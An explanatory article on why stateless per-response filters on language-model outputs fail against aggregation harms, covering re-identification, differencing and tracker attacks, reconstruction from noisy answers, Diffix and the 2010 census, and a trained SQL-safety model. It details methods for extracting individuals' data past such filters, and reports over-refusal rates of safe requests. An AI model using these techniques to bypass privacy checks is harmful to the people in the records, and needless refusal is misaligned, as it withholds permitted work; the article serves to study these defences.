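# Per-response content filters and harms that arise only from combining many harmless outputs

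## Harmless facts, identifying combinations and what a per-response filter sees

A per-response filter is a program that reads one output of a language model and allows or blocks it without using any earlier output. Operators place these filters between a model and its users to catch responses that do damage by themselves, such as one that gives a stranger's home address. Other harms arise only when someone combines several responses. A person's employer, home town, age and illness can each appear in a separate answer that nobody would object to, but the four facts together may fit only one person in the country. Aggregation means combining disclosed facts to learn something that none of them reveals alone. Census offices and hospitals have struggled with it for decades, and language models that answer questions about people create the same problem.

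A filter that judges each output alone mostly cannot limit harms that arise only from combining outputs. It can guarantee something about each response, such as that it contains no name, but such a guarantee extends to a collection of responses only under narrow conditions. Each response has to leak no more than a measured amount, usually because the system adds random noise, and something has to limit how many responses one party collects. Counting responses requires memory, which a per-response filter by definition lacks.

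### What goes into the filter and what does not

A per-response filter takes a response, often with the request that prompted it, and returns "allow" or "block". It is stateless, meaning that it gives the same input the same verdict whether the response is a user's first or thousandth. A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier requests or responses and uses it to make decisions. Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that finds personal details in text and replaces them with placeholders, is stateless. Panjwani (2026) points out in *CAMP* that it works on one message at a time and carries nothing over to the next. This design is attractive because an operator can test it on single responses and run it without storing a log of what people asked, which would itself be a privacy risk.

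A per-response filter cannot take into account earlier outputs or anything else outside the one response. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) gives the example of a medical table with columns for physician, patient and medication. A list of each physician's patients may be harmless, and so may a list of the medications each physician prescribes. But if a physician has only one patient, the two lists together reveal that patient's medication.

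A per-response filter also lacks access to the outputs other users receive. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, considers only a single analyst querying a dataset, because one analyst can stand in for any group that colludes. Two users who pool their answers know whatever one user would know after asking both sets of questions, but the service may treat them as unrelated.

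Readers can also combine harmless facts with information they find elsewhere. The Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees removed the names from the records of about 135,000 employees and family members, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave names alongside birth dates, sexes and postcodes. Six people on the list shared the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his postcode. This identified Weld's medical record, but inspecting the medical file alone could not have revealed the voter list.

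Finally, a response does not show the reader's purpose. A manager planning next year's budget and a colleague trying to work out what one person earns could get the same answer about average pay in a department.

Memory would give the filter access to earlier outputs, but this would include other users' outputs only where the service could tell that the accounts belonged together. Memory would not give the filter the voter list or reveal the reader's intentions.

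### Why three details are often enough

Birth date, postcode and sex form what statisticians call a quasi-identifier: a set of details that names nobody but can single someone out in combination. Sweeney credits the term to the statistician Tore Dalenius. (The word also serves for each detail in the set.)

Information theory gives a quick way to measure how well such a set identifies someone. A fact that is true of a fraction p of the population carries −log₂ p bits of information about who someone is, as a primer by the digital-rights group EFF explains. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one of 330 million people takes log₂ 330,000,000, or about 28.3 bits.

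Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that a birth date supplies about 14.9 bits of information. A postcode supplies 15.0 bits if people are spread evenly among the 33,233 US postcode areas in the 2000 census. Sex adds 1 bit.

14.9 + 15.0 + 1 = 30.9 bits, against the 28.3 needed

The surplus of 2.6 bits means there are about six possible combinations for every American. The ratio is about the same within an average zip code, which has 9,330 people and 56,940 possible pairings of birth date and sex (Cook, 2018, *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*). Most pairings therefore belong to nobody, and many belong to exactly one person.

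Bits can be added only when the facts are independent. Someone who already knows a birthday learns nothing from the star sign. Postcodes also vary in population. Using real postcode populations, Cook gets 13.8 bits for the postcode and 29.7 in total, still above the threshold, but by a smaller margin. These figures are averages, and individual postcodes can differ widely. EFF compares two American postcodes, one with 21,733 residents and one with 452, and knowing that someone lives in the smaller one provides 5.6 more bits. According to *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics*, the median postcode has about 2,700 residents in the US and 19 in Canada. A filter that assigns the same risk to every postcode will badly misjudge some of them.

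Fewer people are unique in real populations than an even spread would suggest, but the share can still be large. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census data to estimate that the combination of postcode, sex and full birth date was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million). The figure fell to 53% when town replaced postcode, and to 18% when county did.

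Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise and got 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for 1990. He could not explain why his figures differed because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. He guessed that the gap came partly from the 1990 data, which gave ages by postcode only for a sample and only in five-year bands. Golle counted the people in a postcode who share a sex and a year of birth, and assumed that births fall evenly over the year. If there are n such people, the chance that a given one shares a birthday with none of the others is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. That comes to 95% when n is 20, 58% when n is 200 and 6% when n is 1,000. Golle's figure is safer to rely on because he published the whole procedure, which is simple enough to check. By either estimate, most Americans have a unique combination of postcode, sex and date of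 birth.

Golle also found that replacing the full birth date with the year of birth cut the share of people who could be uniquely identified from 63% to 0.2%. Making a detail less precise before releasing it can therefore greatly reduce the risk of identification, provided nobody releases the precise version elsewhere.

Identifying someone from a unique record takes a list with the person's name on it, and real lists have gaps. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, a review of the US rule on stripping identifiers from health records, cites Barth-Jones on the "myth of the perfect population register": a record that matches one voter might belong to somebody who never registered. The objection is sound, and Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) quantified it in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative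 models*. They fitted a statistical model to census samples and estimated that Weld had a 58% chance of being unique on his three details, which gave Sweeney's match a 77% chance of being correct. If the medical file had also listed his number of children (five), that second figure would have been 99.8%. They also estimate that 99.98% of Americans could be correctly re-identified in any dataset using 15 demographic details. A fourth fact therefore removes most of the doubt that remains with three, and a fourth is not hard to get in a long conversation.

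Rating each part of a combination is also not enough to judge the whole. Sweeney prints a table of 12 patients. Six are black and six are white, and seven are men and five are women, but only one is a white woman.

### Minimum group sizes, and two hospitals

A natural defense is to make each person share their quasi-identifier values with others. A table satisfies k-anonymity when every combination of these values occurs at least k times, so that nobody can match an outside record to fewer than k rows. The data holder achieves this by making values less specific, such as replacing a full birth date with 1965 or the postcode 02138 with 0213*. The guarantee holds only if the holder correctly identifies which columns also appear in outside sources, an assumption Sweeney states explicitly.

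k-anonymity is a property of one release, much as a filter's verdict is a property of one response, and it fails in the same way. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, work through a case with two hospitals in one city. One publishes its discharge records with k = 4 and the other with k = 6. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, knows her postcode and knows that she recently visited both. She could be any of four patients in the first table, whose conditions are AIDS, heart disease and (twice) a viral infection. In the second she could be any of six, with AIDS, flu, tuberculosis or cancer. AIDS is the only condition on both lists. Each hospital kept its promise, and the employer has the diagnosis.

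Sweeney had already found that combining two k-anonymous versions of the same table can break their anonymity. She proposed that the data holder either treat every column of the first release as known to outsiders when preparing the next one, or build the next one from the first. This rule is stateful, and it works for a holder who controls all the releases. Neither hospital controlled or knew what the other would publish, so even a perfect record of its own releases would not have helped.

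US government secrecy rules account for the same effect. Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that itself merits secrecy.

### Four places where the problem arises

With language models, the problem takes four forms, which differ in who is harmed and in how much of the combined information any defender has.

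A model may answer questions about confidential records, such as a hospital's patient files or a company's payroll, with a filter between the model and the person asking. The harm falls on the people in the records, who are usually not part of the conversation. Dwork and colleagues survey attacks in this setting, where an attacker starts from "seemingly innocuous released information" and works back to individuals. The simplest method is differencing, which means subtracting one permitted statistic from another. The operator has one advantage in that it holds the records, so in principle it can compute what any set of answers would reveal.

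A model may instead help a user build a profile of somebody from public text such as forum posts, reviews or an old staff page. The harm falls on the person who wrote the posts, who may never have used the service. The filter again stands between model and user, but the raw material is already public, so blocking a response withholds only the model's work in reading and combining it. The value of that work has to be measured. Panjwani cites research by Staab and colleagues showing that language models can infer a writer's location, age and profession from text that contains no explicit identifiers.

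Sometimes the person at risk is the user. An agent that books, buys or applies for things on someone's behalf has to pass details to outside services, and here the filter checks what the agent sends out. Panjwani describes a customer talking to a banking assistant that runs on another company's model. The customer gives a name in one message, a city two messages later, then an employer, then an annual income. Panjwani holds that no single message would trigger an ordinary masking tool. That seems too strong for the name, since such tools look for names, but an employer or an income could easily pass. Assistants of this type send the whole conversation so far to the outside model at every turn, so the complete profile sits in that company's logs without anyone having to assemble it.

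Finally, several agents may each hold part of the data. In an example from Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has the purchase records and a third has the insurance claims. By questioning all three, an outsider learns that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. The outsider can then infer, to John's harm, that he is probably worried about his heart. Each agent filters its own responses using only its own table, the questions it receives and a general description of the data the others store, so none of them can detect the combination. Blocking every combination would also block legitimate uses, and joining tables is often the reason for having the agents. Patil and colleagues mention linking purchase histories and flagging redundant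 insurance claims as examples.

### A firm with 12 staff

The confidential-records setting is the easiest to reason about exactly, and a very small case is enough. Suppose a firm with 12 staff gives its managers an assistant that answers questions over the personnel records. The records hold each person's name, sex, date of birth, department, start date, salary and sick leave. The assistant computes exact answers, and a per-response filter checks each one before it appears on the screen. The filter blocks an answer if it

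- names a member of staff,
- describes a group of fewer than five people, or
- reports a count below five.

The filter allows the average salary of all 12 employees. It blocks the average for a three-person accounts department and the statement that two people were on long-term sick leave last year. It keeps no record of what it has allowed. Everyone at the firm also knows, without asking the assistant, who works in which department and who joined most recently.

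## Disclosure rules for single statistics and how subtraction defeats them

The rules in the firm's filter come from official statistics. Statistical offices have to publish figures about people and companies without revealing what any one of them reported, and they were screening their outputs for such disclosures long before language models existed. Their methods are called statistical disclosure control. Many are rules that a clerk or a program can apply to one table at a time, so their record is the longest test of per-response filtering.

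### Rules for one table

The simplest rule is a minimum cell count, or threshold, which requires every figure in a table to rest on at least a set number of people or companies. Griffiths, Greci and colleagues (2019) explain it in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* with an example of two rival companies. If an office publishes their combined turnover of £1,000,000, Company A can subtract its own £400,000 and learn that Company B's turnover was £600,000. If the total instead covers three companies and comes to £1,200,000, Company A learns only that its two rivals had a combined turnover of £800,000.

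Three is therefore the lowest threshold that works, provided the companies do not share information with each other. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, says it is also the only threshold with an objective basis. In practice, thresholds range from three to 30, and ten is the most common. Ritchie traces ten to a research facility at the UK's Office for National Statistics, which adopted it in 2003, partly because of simulations that have since been lost. Other organisations seem to have adopted ten because it was already widely used.

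A rule that only counts contributors does not catch a cell in which one or two of them account for most of the total. Suppose the third company is tiny, with a turnover of £30,000. The total is now £1,030,000, and by subtracting its own turnover, Company A can work out that Company B's is at most £630,000, only 5% above the true figure. Statistical offices have two more rules for such totals. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's guidance for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, includes both.

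- Under the (n, k) dominance rule, a cell is unsafe if its n largest contributors make up more than k% of the total. With n = 2 and k = 90 this cell fails, because Companies A and B account for 97% of it.
- Under the p% rule, a cell is unsafe if the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest one's value to within p%. That happens when total − largest − second largest < (p/100) × largest. Here the left side is £30,000. With p = 10 the right side is £60,000, so the cell fails again.

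Neither rule helps with counts of people, because each person contributes exactly one. Counts have a different weakness, which statisticians call group disclosure. If all five people in the sales department took sick leave, the answer "five out of five" meets a threshold of five but reveals that every one of them took leave. *Output checking*, a set of training slides, includes "no group disclosure" among its rules of thumb. The firm's filter has no such rule, but one would be easy to add because the problem is visible in a single answer.

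### Blank cells and how to fill them in

When a cell fails the disclosure rule, the office can leave it blank, which is called primary suppression. The invented table below shows staff who took sick leave at a larger employer, with a threshold of ten and one blank cell.

| | North | South | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14 | – | 12 | 29 |
| Men | 11 | 16 | 13 | 40 |
| Total | 25 | 19 | 25 | 69 |

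Anyone can fill in the blank: 29 − 14 − 12 = 3. The column gives the same answer, 19 − 16 = 3.

The usual response is secondary suppression, blanking other cells to protect the first one. One more blank in the women's row would not be enough, because a reader could still find the number by subtraction in the South column. The office has to blank four cells that form a rectangle, here the counts of women and men in both North and South. A reader can then work out only that the number of women in the South is between 0 and 17. To achieve this, the office withholds three figures that were harmless by themselves, leaving only two of the six inner cells.

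Secondary suppression already does more than a per-response filter could if each cell were a separate response, because whether the 14 is safe depends on the other cells. It works because the office can see the whole table, but it fails when a different table contains the missing total. In an example from Ritchie, one table shows 40 residents aged 60 to 64. A second table splits the same residents by education. It shows 36 without a degree, prints "<5" for those with one, and adjusts the row total to 36 so that nobody can find the hidden count by subtracting within the table. Subtracting 36 from the 40 in the first table still reveals that 4 residents have a degree.

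A higher threshold can make this worse, because it creates more blanks that can be filled in from other tables. Ritchie simulated the two-table case with 5,000 people. At a threshold of three, no run exposed a cell below the threshold. At a threshold of 30, half of the runs did.

### Two answers about 12 people

The firm's assistant can reveal one person's medical leave even when it withholds no figures. Suppose the newest employee transferred from a sister company this year, so last year's leave is on file. A manager asks how many staff took medical leave last year, and the answer is 7 of 12. The manager then asks about those who joined before this year, and the answer is 6 of 11. Neither answer names anybody, and the filter allows both because each group and each count is above five. Subtracting the second answer from the first shows that the newest employee took medical leave.

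7 − 6 = 1

The one person who joined this year took medical leave, and everyone at the firm knows who that is. Subtracting one answer from another to learn about an individual is called differencing. If the second answer had been 7, the manager would have learned that the newest employee took no leave, so the two questions reveal whether that person took leave in either case.

Averages are just as vulnerable to subtraction. If the average salary is £41,000 for all 12 staff and £40,000 for the 11 other than the newest employee, the totals are £492,000 and £440,000, so the newest employee earns the difference, £52,000.

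*Reconstruction Attacks* (Wu, 2021) describes an employer who asks how many staff who joined before a certain date have a stigmatised illness, then asks again with the date moved one day later. The answers are 417 and 418. If only one person started on that day, the employer learns that this person has the illness. Both counts are too large for any sensible threshold to block.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of accidental disclosures. Ritchie simulated pairs of tables, one covering a population and the other a subset of it, such as residents and homeowners, and checked whether subtraction exposed any group of one or two people. With 500 people and a threshold of three, only 5% of the 16,000 runs exposed no such group. With a threshold of 30, this rose to 52%, but no run kept more than half of the cells in the original tables. On three real datasets, the same kind of subtraction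 exposed no groups of that size. Accidental differencing may therefore be less common than the simulations suggest, but this offers little reassurance when the person asking can choose the questions.

### The tracker

The general form of the trick is nearly fifty years old. In 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, analysed databases that refuse to answer questions about small groups. Building on work by Jan Schlörer, they used this identity:

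count(A and B) = count(A) − count(A and not B)

At the firm, A is "took medical leave" and B is "joined this year". The filter would block the count of "A and B", which is one, but it allows the counts of "A" and "A and not B". Subtracting the second from the first gives the blocked count. The group "A and not B" is called a tracker because it helps someone track down facts about a person.

Denning and colleagues assumed a stricter rule than the firm's. Their database of n records rejects any question about fewer than k people or more than n − k. The upper limit matters because anyone who knows the overall total can subtract the total for everyone except one person to get that person's figure. Their invented example also has 12 staff, with k = 2. Professor Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors, so the database will not give her salary. It will give the total for all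 five women, $90,000, and the total for the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. Subtracting the second total from the first gives Dodd's salary, $15,000.

That method depends on already knowing enough about Dodd to single her out. The paper's main contribution is a general tracker, which works for any forbidden group and needs no advance knowledge about anyone. A general tracker can be any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members, such as the seven men. If C is the forbidden group, adding the total for "C or a man" to the total for "C or a woman" counts everybody once and the members of C one extra time. Subtracting the total for everybody leaves the total for C. For Dodd, this is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15, in thousands of dollars.

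A larger k would not reliably prevent this. Denning and colleagues prove that a general tracker exists whenever k is at most a quarter of n and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. With a pair of groups instead of one, the method works up to a third of n. To rule out both, an operator would have to refuse every question about less than a third or more than two thirds of the database, and trackers for particular individuals would usually still exist. The firm's threshold of five is already more than a third of 12. If the firm added the matching upper limit, managers could ask only about groups of five, six or seven, and could no longer get the average salary of the whole staff. But they could still work out one person's salary from the average for a group of seven and the average for the other six members.

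The paper concludes that complete secrecy is incompatible with exact statistics for arbitrary subsets. An assistant that computes exact answers to plain-English questions offers such statistics. Avoiding the conflict requires either making the answers inexact or stopping people from choosing arbitrary subsets.

One proposal along the second line is to divide the records into fixed blocks and answer only about whole blocks. Subtracting one answer from another can then isolate a block but never a person. The firm could split its staff into two blocks of six and answer questions about either block or about all 12. This is one of the few rules that a filter with no memory could enforce and that subtraction does not defeat. However, nobody can ask about a department unless it happens to be a block. The proof also requires the records to stay the same. When a thirteenth person joins, one block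 grows from six to seven, and its totals before and after differ by that person's salary.

### What human checkers remember

Secure research centres face the same problem, but people do the screening. Researchers analyse confidential records inside a closed system, and staff must check results before they leave it. DARE UK's *SACRO*, a project to automate part of this work, reports that two experts typically check each output, and describes the process as expensive and a bottleneck.

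These checkers know that a threshold is not enough. In their handbook for checkers, Griffiths and colleagues warn that "tables cannot be judged in isolation", because two tables may each meet the threshold and still differ by one person. They advise checkers to find out how many people are in each subgroup in other tables and graphs, and what is already public. A checker can also ask the researcher questions, and may release a small count that looks harmless or withhold a large one that does not. A per-response filter has almost none of the information that checkers use.

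Ritchie describes two policies on differencing, the subtraction of one published table from another. Under "strong differencing", the organisation ensures there is no reasonable chance of such a subtraction, so the first table published limits all later ones. This is feasible for a statistical office that plans its tables in advance and can check them side by side. It is much harder for a research centre, whose users decide what to tabulate as they go. Most centres therefore follow "weak differencing", weighing the chance of a harmful subtraction against the public benefit of the table. A dissertation by Diack presents a software package that grew out of a spreadsheet for tracking differencing, an idea that came from a contact at National Records of Scotland.

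Ritchie acknowledges that differencing "has no theoretical solution". For any table there is another that differs from it by single individuals. Even if the centre never releases that second table, someone might be able to assemble it from several others. To prove a table safe, a checker would need to know every other table that anyone has made or will make from the same data. Statistical offices do not have the computing time to test all combinations of their own tables, let alone future ones. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) says output checkers treat the risks of research as fundamentally unknowable, which annoys statisticians who would like to model them.

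Research centres can tolerate this partly because of who their users are. The researchers are trained, the centre knows their names, and a small difference between two tables does harm only if somebody notices it. A company-wide assistant has users who know the people in the records and may be curious about them. It also answers too many questions for two experts to read them all.

A centre's records also cover only its own releases, so they offer no protection in a case like Alice's, where two hospitals' tables together revealed her diagnosis. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith call this a composition attack. The attacker only compares two lists and does no arithmetic, so rules designed to catch subtraction would not have caught it either.

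### The same problem in plain language

Several commercial analytics platforms now let staff question a company database in ordinary language. A language model translates each question into SQL, the standard database query language, and the database runs the query. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that legitimate queries to such systems can add up to a disclosure that ordinary access controls may miss.

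In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to recognise when this is happening. The operator writes a rule in plain language, such as one protecting the names of students with learning disabilities. The model gets this rule, the database layout, the earlier questions and the new question, and either writes the SQL or refuses. The defence is stateful because the model's input includes the earlier questions.

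Liu and colleagues sort unsafe requests into nine types. Three of them are forms of differencing. In a complement query, someone gets a list of all students and a list of those without a disability, and compares them. Boundary probing moves the edge of a range by one record, much like Wu's change of date. Aggregation inference subtracts sums and averages. Two more types link answers instead of subtracting them. For example, one answer shows that the student ranked tenth has a disability, and another gives that student's name. The other four types are guessing record by record, asking directly, trying to override the rule, and trying to distract the model from it.

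A larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote 28,883 training examples on 2,000 synthetic databases. Each example has one to three questions. Many of the safe examples are near copies of unsafe ones, with a crucial query changed so that the inference no longer works. This should teach the model to judge the questions together instead of reacting to sensitive words. Every example also includes written reasoning, first about whether the new question is safe given the earlier ones, then about how to write the SQL.

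Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on these examples. Each model then made eight attempts at each example, and a second round of training favored attempts that got both the safety verdict and the SQL right over attempts that got either wrong. If only one half of an attempt was wrong, the researchers replaced its correct half with the text from the good attempt, so that the two versions differed only in the mistake.

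They tested the models on ShieldSQL, a benchmark they built for this work, and on the older SecureSQL benchmark. The table gives the percentage of cases that Llama 3 8B correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldSQL, all cases | 52.4 | 84.6 |
| – complement queries | 52.0 | 96.0 |
| – boundary probing | 41.5 | 95.1 |
| – aggregation inference | 53.3 | 80.0 |
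| – safe requests | 57.3 | 84.3 |
| SecureSQL, all cases | 54.9 | 64.4 |
| – direct requests | 74.1 | 45.0 |
| – inference | 56.9 | 69.5 |
| – safe requests | 43.6 | 79.1 |

The ShieldSQL results are good for such a small model. The much larger GPT-4o scored 79.1% on the same test without special training. A model that sees the earlier questions can evidently learn to spot subtraction. The small model still let through one in five aggregation inferences, and a single miss is enough to expose the person in the records. It also refused about 16% of the safe requests.

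The SecureSQL results are a reason for caution. The same process produced ShieldSQL and the training data, with four students checking the examples, so ShieldSQL partly measures how well the model learned that process's patterns. On SecureSQL, which predates that process, the trained model missed 55% of the requests that directly asked for protected information, more than twice as many as before training. The untrained model caught more of them largely because it refused so many requests, including over half of the safe ones.

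Neither benchmark involves long conversations. SecureSQL averages 1.15 questions per case, so most of it does not test inference across questions, and ShieldSQL averages 1.95. Liu and colleagues found that most of the other methods got worse as the number of questions rose, while their own held steady, but the range covered only a few questions. These tests don't show how the model would handle a manager who asks about all 12 staff in March and about 11 of them in June.

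## Rebuilding records from many approximate answers

Differencing works because the answers are exact. Suppose the firm's assistant reported only that roughly seven of the 12 staff took medical leave last year, and roughly six of the 11 who joined before this year. A manager who subtracted one figure from the other would learn almost nothing about the newest employee. Blurring is especially appealing for a per-response filter, which can round a number or add a little random error to it without storing earlier answers.

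Someone who collects enough approximate answers can often work out the underlying records. In a reconstruction attack, each answer constrains what the records could be, and the attacker solves for records that satisfy all the constraints.

### Four people and three totals

Take four employees and write x₁ to x₄ for whether each took medical leave, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Leave aside the rule about small groups, so that the arithmetic stays short. The assistant gives three exact totals:

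x₁ + x₂ = 1,  x₂ + x₃ = 2,  x₃ + x₄ = 1

There are 16 possible combinations before the first question. The total for employees 1 and 2 narrows these to eight. The total for employees 2 and 3 shows that both took leave, so employee 1 did not, and only two combinations remain. The last total shows that employee 4 did not take leave either. Nobody asked about any one person alone, and none of the groups is another group plus one person, so a check for differencing would have found nothing.

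An approximate total would rule out fewer combinations than an exact one, so the attacker would need more totals. How many more depends on the size of the errors.

### How large the errors have to be

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim imagined a dataset of n people, each with one secret yes-or-no value, and an attacker who can ask how many people in any chosen group have a yes. Each answer may be off by up to E. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of n values that agrees with every answer to within E. Dinur and Nissim proved that any such list is wrong about at most 4E people.

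*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. Let d be the number of people whose true value is yes but whom the attacker's list marks as no. The attacker asked about every group, including this one. The group's true count is d, and its count in the list is 0. The answer was within E of the true count, and also within E of the list's count, because otherwise the attacker would have rejected the list. So d is at most 2E. The same argument applies to people wrongly marked as yes, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people in total. The search always finds a list, because the true values fit all the answers.

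In a company of 1,000 people, answers that are off by as much as 25 would still let the attacker get at least 900 people right, even though an answer like "roughly 480 of them" hardly looks like a disclosure.

Asking about every possible group becomes impractical as the dataset grows, because n people can form 2ⁿ groups. That is 4,096 for the 12-person firm but more than 10³⁰ for a hundred people. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) object in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* that asking all the questions would take years or decades once n reaches 100. If anything, that estimate is too low.

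Dinur and Nissim also had a version that needs far fewer questions, about n log² n, each about a random group. (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues state it with a number of questions proportional to n.) This version needs more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of n.

The square root comes from the way mistakes cancel. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about 100 people. A random group will contain about 50 of them. Each wrong "no" makes the list's count for the group one too low, and each wrong "yes" makes it one too high. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, they mostly cancel, but a gap of about five typically remains, which is half the square root of 100. (If one kind is more common, the gap is larger.) Now suppose the answers are accurate to within one. Any list whose count is more than two away from the true count will conflict with the answer. This list will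 be that far off on more than half of all random questions, so it will soon be ruled out. Each question eliminates a good share of the remaining bad lists, which is why a number of questions roughly proportional to n is enough to rule out the bad lists among all 2ⁿ.

By the same reasoning, if the answers have errors of size E, the rebuilt records can contain roughly E² undetected mistakes, so the attack stops working when E is comparable to √n.

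Trying all 2ⁿ lists one at a time is as impractical as asking 2ⁿ questions, so the attacker lets the unknowns take fractional values. The attacker looks for numbers x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, such that for every group the sum of its members' values is within E of the answer. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns. The attacker then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

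Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer point out that errors of order √n may be quite tolerable. For a dataset of a million people, √n is 1,000, which matters little in a count of several hundred thousand. That is fair for national statistics, but in the 12-person firm √n is about 3.5, and an assistant that puts the medical leave count at seven, give or take three or four, is not much use.

Errors of that size do not guarantee privacy either. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues give the example of an operator who discards a random half of the records and answers every question by scaling up results from the other half. Nobody can reconstruct the discarded half, and the sampling error is around √n, but the system may reveal everything about the people whose records were kept.

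### What the theorem implies for a filter

A random group contains about half the people in the dataset, so it easily meets a minimum group size unless the dataset is tiny. The questions also don't name anyone. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues stress that in this model the attacker cannot single anyone out by name, and that people differ only in their data. Combinations of ordinary details, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, are enough to define the groups.

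A filter that checks for names, small groups, small counts and excessive precision would therefore allow the answers the attack needs. The attacker's ability to rebuild the records depends on the size of the errors and the number of answers, and a filter without memory controls only the errors. If nothing limits the number of answers, the errors must be very large to prevent reconstruction. With unlimited questions about 1,000 people, the 4E bound remains informative until the errors reach 250.

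Making some answers badly wrong does little to protect the records. According to Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, an attacker can still rebuild them efficiently if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong, and slowly if 49% are. In a textbook they quote, Dwork and Roth say that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy, and call this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery.

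Some narrow families of questions, such as histograms and counts of people above or below a cut-off, are exceptions because they don't give the attacker enough variety. An operator can answer them privately with errors well below √n. An assistant that accepts any question in plain English does not have this option unless its operator gives up most of what makes it convenient.

### Diffix

The startup Aircloak sold Diffix, a system meant to get around the theorem. It sat between an analyst and a confidential database and answered an unlimited number of statistical questions, adding only a small error to each answer. Aircloak advertised it as compliant with the EU's data protection law and reported that the French regulator had evaluated it against the law's criteria for anonymity.

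If a system draws fresh noise each time, anyone can repeat a question and average the noise away. Diffix therefore derived part of its noise from the records that the answer covered, so that two differently worded questions about the same people shared that part of the error. To guard against reconstruction, it derived another part from the question itself, adding a layer of noise for every condition the analyst included. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020), a companion piece to the theory by the same four researchers, explains that the obvious way to ask about a random group is to list its members, and each member on the list is another condition. A hundred layers, each with a standard deviation of one, add up to a standard deviation of ten, so the noise grew with the square root of the group's size, as the theorem requires. Diffix also withheld small counts, flattened extreme values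 and rejected many kinds of question.

Aircloak invited researchers to attack its system, with prizes of up to $5,000. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) describe their attack on a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers and tried to learn which loans had a particular status. They found short descriptions that picked out effectively random groups of clients, which kept the noise in the answers to a standard deviation of four.

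They asked 3,500 questions about each of four ranges of clients, which contained 73, 110, 130 and 142 people. The linear program got all 455 right.

Subtracting one of these answers from another would have revealed very little, because the result has noise with a standard deviation of about 5.7, much larger than a difference of one person. The attack worked because there were between 25 and 48 answers per person, and Cohen and Nissim think they asked more questions than they needed to. They simulated 100 people with the same noise and found that average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050. Adding noise reduced accuracy only gradually. With 2,550 questions, accuracy stayed at or above 95% until the standard deviation reached seven, on groups of around 50 people. Each simulated reconstruction took less than four seconds on a laptop.

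Cohen and Nissim also tested whether they could do without the advantage of knowing the clients' numbers in advance. In another simulation, they used the same method to find which of 100 possible numbers belonged to clients. It identified 11 of the 12 clients' numbers and no false ones, even though the simulated system withheld small counts.

Aircloak responded by restricting what analysts could do with columns that identify individuals. In 2020 Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman attacked the new version using a table of taxi rides. They told the rides apart by a combination of ordinary details, much as Sweeney had identified people by birth date, postcode and sex, and determined with over 95% accuracy whether the passenger paid by card or in cash. Aircloak then further restricted the questions analysts could ask.

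Aircloak deserves credit for inviting the attacks and fixing the flaws they exposed, but both fixes changed which individual questions Diffix would accept without limiting how many an analyst could ask. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes this as an arms race that may never end, because the operator blocks the most recent attack without accounting for the cumulative effect of harmless questions. An operator who keeps adding rules to a per-response filter has much the same problem.

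### The 2010 US census

A published table is also a set of answers. The 2010 US census produced more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables, covering 308,745,538 people. Most of the tables went down to the census block, which may have only one resident.

Before tabulating, the Census Bureau protected its data mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of households elsewhere. It also took other precautions, such as using partly synthetic data for people in institutions and other group quarters. It regarded the swapped file as confidential and would release individual records from it only as a 10% sample, with locations no more precise than areas of at least 100,000 people. But it published block-level tables computed from the same file without further protection, reasoning that totals are safer than records.

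Abowd, Adams and colleagues, all Bureau employees or contractors at the time, tested that theory in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2025). They took 34 of the 180 sets of tables, wrote each statistic as an equation about individual records, and used an optimisation program to find records that fit. Each record listed a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

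One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. One census table gives their ages by sex, another shows that four were white and 12 were black, and others break down age and sex by race. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables. It includes just one white man, aged 67 to 69, and no other man in that age band. Anyone who knows that a man of that age lived there can learn how the census recorded his race and ethnicity.

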